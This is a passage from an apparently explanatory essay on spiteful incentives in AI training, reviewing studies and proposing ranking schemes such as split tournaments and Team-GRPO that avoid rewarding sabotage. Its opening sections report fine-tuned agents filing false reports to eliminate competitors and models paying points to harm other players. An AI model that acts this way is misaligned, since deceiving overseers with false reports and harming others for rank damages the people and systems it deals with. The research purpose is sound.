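Ye and Steinhardt scored the tool on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing everyone else, with 1 meaning no better than chance. With the fine-tuned Qwen agents, it scored 1.33 on social media and 1.10 in the chatbot competition. It scored 3.14 in the fishing simulation because the same agents mostly reported real violations there.

The researchers see this difference as evidence of strategy, since removing any competitor frees up votes, while removing someone who overfishes protects the lake. Some of the misaligned agents also wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors. This fits selfishness better than a general wish to harm others. However, removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else, so a purely selfish agent would have some reason to file false reports there too.

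Increasing the number of agents from 16 to 64 did not significantly change the rate of false reports. If each of 64 users casts one vote and the agents share the votes equally, removing one agent gains each survivor about 0.27 votes a round when there are 16 agents, and about 0.016 when there are 64. But agents lost nothing by filing a report, so even the smaller gain made filing worthwhile.

### Paying to lower another's payoff

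The clearest evidence comes from games in which a model must give something up to harm another player. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models on games that included choices between point allocations. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score. The paper calls this "spite-driven" but also describes the model as putting its relative position ahead of its own payoff, which is a different motive.

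Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, made defensive choices at first, became more aggressive when it fell behind, and later settled on a balanced option. This looks more like concern about its position than ill will, which would not depend on who was ahead. But individual exchanges don't show how often models make such choices.

When a model gives up points to lower another player's score, the scores just before that choice can rule out some explanations for it. In a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model and its partner each start with 100 points. The model gives away 50, which the game doubles to 100 for the partner, but the partner gives nothing back, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, which would make the scores 44 and 170. The model would still be behind,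 so a goal of improving its rank would not explain that choice, but a goal of narrowing the gap, punishing the partner or simply making it lose points might.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone. They could then pay to punish one another, and some punished the players who had contributed most. Rank doesn't explain this result either, because in the usual version of the game everyone receives an equal share of the fund, so the top contributors already have less than the others.

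The models that punished generous players did so from the first round. This could be spite, but they may simply have been picking out whoever had made the most conspicuous contribution. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors instead. The option to punish didn't increase cooperation in models of any size, though it often does among people.

Other tests give models a moral reason to cause harm. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watches another player, the dictator, divide 30 points with a third player. The model has 10 points and can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the trial, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The paper interprets the models' choices as enforcement of fairness in which emotion outweighs the loss of points. Even an equal split leaves the dictator with 15 points, more than the model has, so a model concerned only with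 its rank would have a reason to punish fair dictators too, while one that cared about fairness would spare them.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment with people that removed any material reason for harm. Participants could spend their own tokens to destroy someone else's bonus, and each token spent destroyed five. The researchers told them that nobody would gain from this. But the targets had used a language model to do their task, so participants may have thought the targets didn't deserve the bonus. A test of spite in models would need a target who had earned the bonus fairly.

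### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on relative success and then tested whether it still pursues rank when rank is no longer rewarded. Such a study could use existing games, training the model on Wang and colleagues' trading and bargaining games, which reward only finishing ahead, and testing it on money-burning games.

A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same bargaining games, rewarding one for finishing ahead and the other for the money it earned. Both copies and the untrained original would then play a game with no ranking and no later rounds, in which they could destroy another player's money. The original is needed for comparison because some models already pay to harm others without competitive training.

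Suppose the original model burns money in 10% of trials, the copy trained on earnings in 12%, and the copy trained to finish ahead in 40%. The difference between the two copies would then come from the relative reward. If both copies burned money in 40% of trials, practice at bargaining would be the more likely cause. To rule out pure rank-seeking, the researcher would have to include some offers that target a player who is already behind. The researcher would also have to repeat the training several times, because Piche and colleagues' runs sometimes ended in cooperation and sometimes in greed under the same method.

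## Ranking agents without rewarding harm

Developers have to compare agents to decide which to keep, but the comparison doesn't have to reward sabotage. Ranking rewards harm only if an agent can affect its rivals' scores. Two runners in the same race can trip each other. If they run alone on different days and officials compare their times, the faster runner still wins, but neither can trip the other.

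This condition covers only harm that improves an agent's rank without otherwise benefiting it. It does not cover taking a partner's coins, because the agent gains from having them however the developer ranks it.

### Answers that cannot affect each other

Many developers train language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same question (64 in that project), and a separate reward model scores each one. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage from its reward r:

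(r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then reinforces answers that have a positive advantage, as self-play does with moves. The advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and only one is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer's advantage is 1.73, and each incorrect answer's advantage is −0.58. If a second answer were also correct, each correct answer's advantage would be only 1.

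A correct answer therefore gets more credit when the others are wrong. The model can't use sabotage to gain this credit, because it writes each answer separately and nothing in one answer can make another one wrong.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) makes answers to the same query compete explicitly in repeated tournaments, then rescales the results so that the best answer gets about 1 and the worst gets 0. An answer still can't change what the others contain, but it would score higher if it could bias the comparison against them.

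### When one answer changes another's reward

GRPO works differently when the reward for one answer depends on the others in its group. For example, a developer who wants varied answers might give each one a bonus for differing from the rest. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with K answers in a group, GRPO on average trains each answer to increase:

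its own reward − (the total reward of the other answers) / (K − 1)

This is the answer's relative payoff, which Schaffer's finite populations maximise. Here, the group of K answers takes the place of the population.

Subtracting the average reward can cancel the bonus completely. Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and the developer triples the reward if they differ. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases each answer earns the average, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the bonus.

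The same formula would reward sabotage if the grouped samples were agents in a shared environment. Suppose four copies of a model fish in one lake, and GRPO compares their catches. One copy gives up 1 fish to make another lose 6. The other three lose 2 fish on average, so the saboteur gains 1 fish relative to their average, and training makes the sabotage more likely.

If each copy instead fished in its own lake with its own partners, and GRPO compared the four copies across lakes, the saboteur would fall 1 behind. Piche and colleagues compare repeats of the same game in this way, starting each repeat from the same random conditions to remove differences due to luck. Without this comparison, their method's average score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0.

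*Dr. MAS* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language models. It compares whole runs of the same task, and every agent that contributed to a run receives that run's advantage. An agent that sabotages a teammate also lowers its own score, and it can't affect the teams in other runs.

### Oesterheld's split tournament

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld applies the same condition to tournaments in which people submit programs to play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Usually every program plays every other, and the organisers reward the highest-ranked. Suppose a program occasionally has the chance to lower an opponent's score by 100 points without losing anything or being noticed. Doing so can improve its rank even though it never improves its score.

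Organisers could instead pay entrants in proportion to their scores. Oesterheld considers this impractical, partly because it would pay people just for entering, and an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling regulations. He proposes a different arrangement:

1. The organisers divide the programs into two groups, for example at random.
2. Each program plays every program in the other group and none in its own.
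3. The organisers rank each program only against the others in its own group.

Suppose four programs, W, X, Y and Z, normally earn 10 points per game. W can give up 1 point in each game to make its opponent lose 6. In the split tournament, W and X form one group, and Y and Z form the other.

| Program | Everyone plays everyone, no harm | Everyone plays everyone, W harms | Split, no harm | Split, W harms |
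|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| X | 30 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 30 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| Z | 30 | 24 | 20 | 14 |

When everyone plays everyone, harming lifts W from a tie to first place. If all four programs harmed their opponents, each would finish with only 9 points. In the split tournament, W's only rival is X, which W never plays, so harming Y and Z drops W from a tie to second place. Even if harming didn't lower W's own score, W would still tie with X and gain nothing.

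The same method already exists for contests in which participants judge each other. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) describes it as one way to make a contest impartial, meaning that participants can't improve their chances by what they report about others. Oesterheld also compares his proposal to peer review, where a conference can avoid assigning reviewers papers that compete with their own.

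The split makes the ranking less reliable because each program meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each meets 20 instead of 39. (Oesterheld says 19, but each group contains 20 programs.) The lost reliability matters less when there are many entrants, but so does the incentive to harm. The best programs may also all land in the same group, and a contest that picks one winner from each group will then miss some of them.

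Outsiders can also restore the incentive to harm others by merging the rankings. If W could harm Y and Z without lowering its own score, W and X would each total 20, and Y and Z would each total 14. A merged list would put W in joint first place out of four, ahead of the two programs it had harmed. If the organisers publish the programs, an outsider could even run the full tournament.

To make merging harder, organisers could publish only how far each program finished behind the best in its group. But if similar programs entered both groups, an outsider could use them to work out the original scores. Publishing only the order would prevent this but hide whether second place was close. It might also encourage risky strategies, because a close second would earn less recognition.

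If a developer used the split to train agents, copies of the same agent could end up in both groups. An agent could then help its copies in the other group by harming their rivals, much as a bacterial toxin helps the producer's clone. To prevent this, the developer would have to copy agents only within their own group. Agents in the other group also learn during training, so an agent might gain rank by making them more hostile before they meet its rivals.

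### Fixed standards and larger groups

A fixed standard removes the ranking and lets the agents keep interacting. If a developer keeps every agent that scores at least 10 points, an agent gains nothing from a rival's failure. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting on absolute performance when the candidates interact.

However, a fixed standard doesn't show which of the successful agents is best. The developer also has to raise the standard as agents improve, and setting it at whatever the top fifth achieved would turn it back into a ranking.

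Chess has no score independent of the opponent, so the developer would have to measure wins against a fixed panel of opponents outside the population. Agents can adapt too closely to such a panel, as the Doom agents did to their scripted opponents.

Enlarging the comparison group weakens the incentive to harm rivals but does not remove it, as the dilution rule predicts, and it requires more agents or more samples. It does nothing to prevent harm that an agent can cause at no loss to itself, or harm that hits every rival at once. Oesterheld adds that if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their games are effectively zero-sum no matter how many others take part.

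Larger groups also don't give agents a reason to help each other, because the weight that GRPO places on the other answers' rewards approaches zero as K grows but never becomes positive.

### Rewards shared with other agents

Macé and colleagues also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others. This doesn't work if the developer then ranks the agents who share the reward against each other. Suppose one agent gives up 1 point to make the other lose 3, so they have 9 and 7 instead of 10 each. If each also receives half of the other's score, they finish with 12.5 and 11.5. The agent that did the harm is still ahead and gets copied.

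If each agent also receives a share w of every other agent's score, each lead shrinks to 1 − w times its original size. The order stays the same until w reaches 1, when all the agents tie and comparing them no longer shows which to select. Gao and colleagues find the same problem in GRPO, which learns nothing from a reward that every answer in the group receives equally. The developer has to compare each group with other groups instead, as *Dr. MAS* does with its runs and the Harvest experiment did with its shared reward networks.

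Gao and colleagues' own solution, Team-GRPO, keeps a single group but credits each answer with what it contributes:

K × (the group's average reward − the average it would have without this answer)

They tested the method by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country would. The goal was to match the country's spread of opinion. The reward penalised answers that matched others in the group, so that the model wouldn't always give the most popular answer.

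With two answers per question, this penalty had no effect on GRPO, which converged on the most popular answer. Its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49, while Team-GRPO's fell to 0.08. With four or eight answers, GRPO's error was still about 0.18.

In a test of open-ended writing with two answers per prompt, the Team-GRPO model gave 4.56 distinct answers in ten attempts, compared with 2.65 for GRPO. But its first answer scored lower on quality (8.51 compared with 9.04), and its training signal is somewhat noisier.

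The software can usually recalculate the rewards for written answers with one answer left out. When agents share an environment, the others might have acted differently without one of them, so the software would have to replay the game without that agent or estimate what would have happened.

### Rewarding the weakest member

A stronger form of sharing gives everyone in a group the score of its least successful member. Harming a partner then never raises an agent's score, and lowers it if the partner ends up the least successful.

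Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2022) tested this in *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, using groups of four simulated agents that collected food and could hand it to each other. The researchers evolved populations of 100 agents for 50,000 generations, rewarding each group by the average, lowest or highest amount of food among its members. In some runs the four agents were clones, and in others they were a random sample from the population.

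When the reward depended on the weakest member, groups of clones collected about as much food in total as when it depended on the average, and the four agents shared it almost equally. Groups of random agents collected less and shared less equally. When the reward depended on the most successful agent, one agent collected most of the food while the others kept out of its way or possibly passed food to it. A second set of experiments, with reinforcement learning instead of evolution, gave similar results.

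The group's score doesn't reflect how well the other three members did, so a skilled agent with a weak partner looks no better than the partner. Schossau and colleagues also leave open whether the method works when some agents are selfish.

### Replacing zero-sum tasks

Macé and colleagues also propose replacing zero-sum games with tasks that develop the same abilities without favouring spite. But changing the task isn't enough if the reward still depends on who finishes ahead, as it did in Wang and colleagues' bargaining games.

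Removing the ranking as well means that agents no longer have an incentive to harm others to improve their rank, but they can still gain by taking from others. That incentive was enough to make Piche and colleagues' models greedy.

Some skills also require a real opponent. Macé and colleagues make an exception for safety methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. They acknowledge that developers would need evidence that such changes don't make their systems much less competitive.

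### The condition applied to training schemes

The table applies the condition to the main training schemes and tournaments. Self-play and AlphaStar's league differ from the rest because their zero-sum rewards already make the opponent's loss the learner's gain, whatever the developer compares.

| Scheme | What is compared | How many | Can they affect each other's scores? | What is copied or updated | Does the scheme reward harm? |
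|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum self-play | One side's result and its recent average | Two players per game | No, the results come from different games | One network's weights | Yes, through the game's reward |
| AlphaStar's league | Win rates, to choose opponents and save copies | 12 learners, almost 900 past players | Yes | Each learner's weights; saved copies join the pool | Yes, through the game's reward, but no agent replaces a rival |
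| PBT on separate game levels | Agents in the population | 40 | No | Weights and hyperparameters | No |
| PBT with Doom duels | Agents in the population | 8 | Yes | Weights and settings | Yes |
| PBT in Harvest, individual reward networks | Agents in the population | 50, with five per match | Yes, within a match | Weights, hyperparameters and reward networks | Barely, about 0.02 points per tag |
| GRPO with separate answers | Answers to one question | 64 in *DeepSeekMath* | No | One network's weights | No |
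| GRPO with rewards that depend on the group | Answers to one question | 2 to 8 in Gao and colleagues' training runs | Yes | One network's weights | Yes, most strongly in small groups |
| *Dr. MAS* | Team runs of one task | Several | No | The weights of the team's models | No |
| Tournament, everyone plays everyone | All entrants | 40 in Oesterheld's example | Yes | Nothing, top entrants win prizes | Yes |
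| Split tournament | Entrants in the same group | 20 in the same example | No | Nothing, top entrants win prizes | No |

### Whether less spite invites exploitation

An agent that others know to be spiteful can win concessions, as the firm that maximised relative profit did in the output market. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that removing spite, as they propose, could therefore leave an AI system worse off, because competitors might offer it worse deals if it seems less spiteful.

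They expect the effect to be small because competitors may not know what shaped the system's preferences, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining. They also expect reducing spite to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, in which case the system that gets the worse deals doesn't share human goals anyway. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

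The argument that competitors lack information is weakest when the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, but an agent doesn't need to be spiteful to avoid exploitation. In Piche and colleagues' game of dividing hats, books and balls, an agent that always cooperated earned 68.3 points per round against one that always claimed everything, which earned 141.7. When both agents claimed everything, each earned 82.5. Selfishness alone was enough to protect them, because claiming everything was also the best way to raise their own scores.

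An agent trained with Advantage Alignment earned 82.0 to the greedy agent's 86.5, and about 110 when it played agents trained the same way. The greedy agent exploited unconditional cooperation. But these results don't show whether a spiteful agent could have won larger concessions than a selfish one.

### Spite and justified punishment

Spite is harder to train away when agents also punish others to protect themselves. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour in some cases, but to deter it rather than out of a desire to see the offender suffer. Both motives can lead to the same act, so a developer who penalised every harmful act could produce agents as easy to exploit as the unconditional cooperators.

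The severity of a punishment is some evidence of why an agent punishes. If an offender gains 4 points by cheating and expects to be caught half the time, any penalty above 8 points should deter it. An agent that gives up extra points to impose a penalty of 30 may want more than deterrence, or it may be allowing for offenders who have more to gain or are harder to catch.

Testing whether the agent still punishes in a final meeting doesn't settle the question either, because a vengeful agent and an agent committed to carrying out its threats would both punish then. A threat deters best if the agent will carry it out even when doing so no longer helps. Macé and colleagues say developers might in principle want such punishment policies, though they may be difficult to train.

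A more informative test would use an offender that could not have known it might be punished, with nobody else watching. The threat could not have deterred this offender, and carrying it out would not deter anyone else. An agent that punished anyway would be acting from vengeance or habit, or because it didn't believe these conditions held.

Macé and colleagues also suggest examining an agent's reasoning when it punishes another. But people often describe revenge as deterrence, and a model trained on their writing might do the same.
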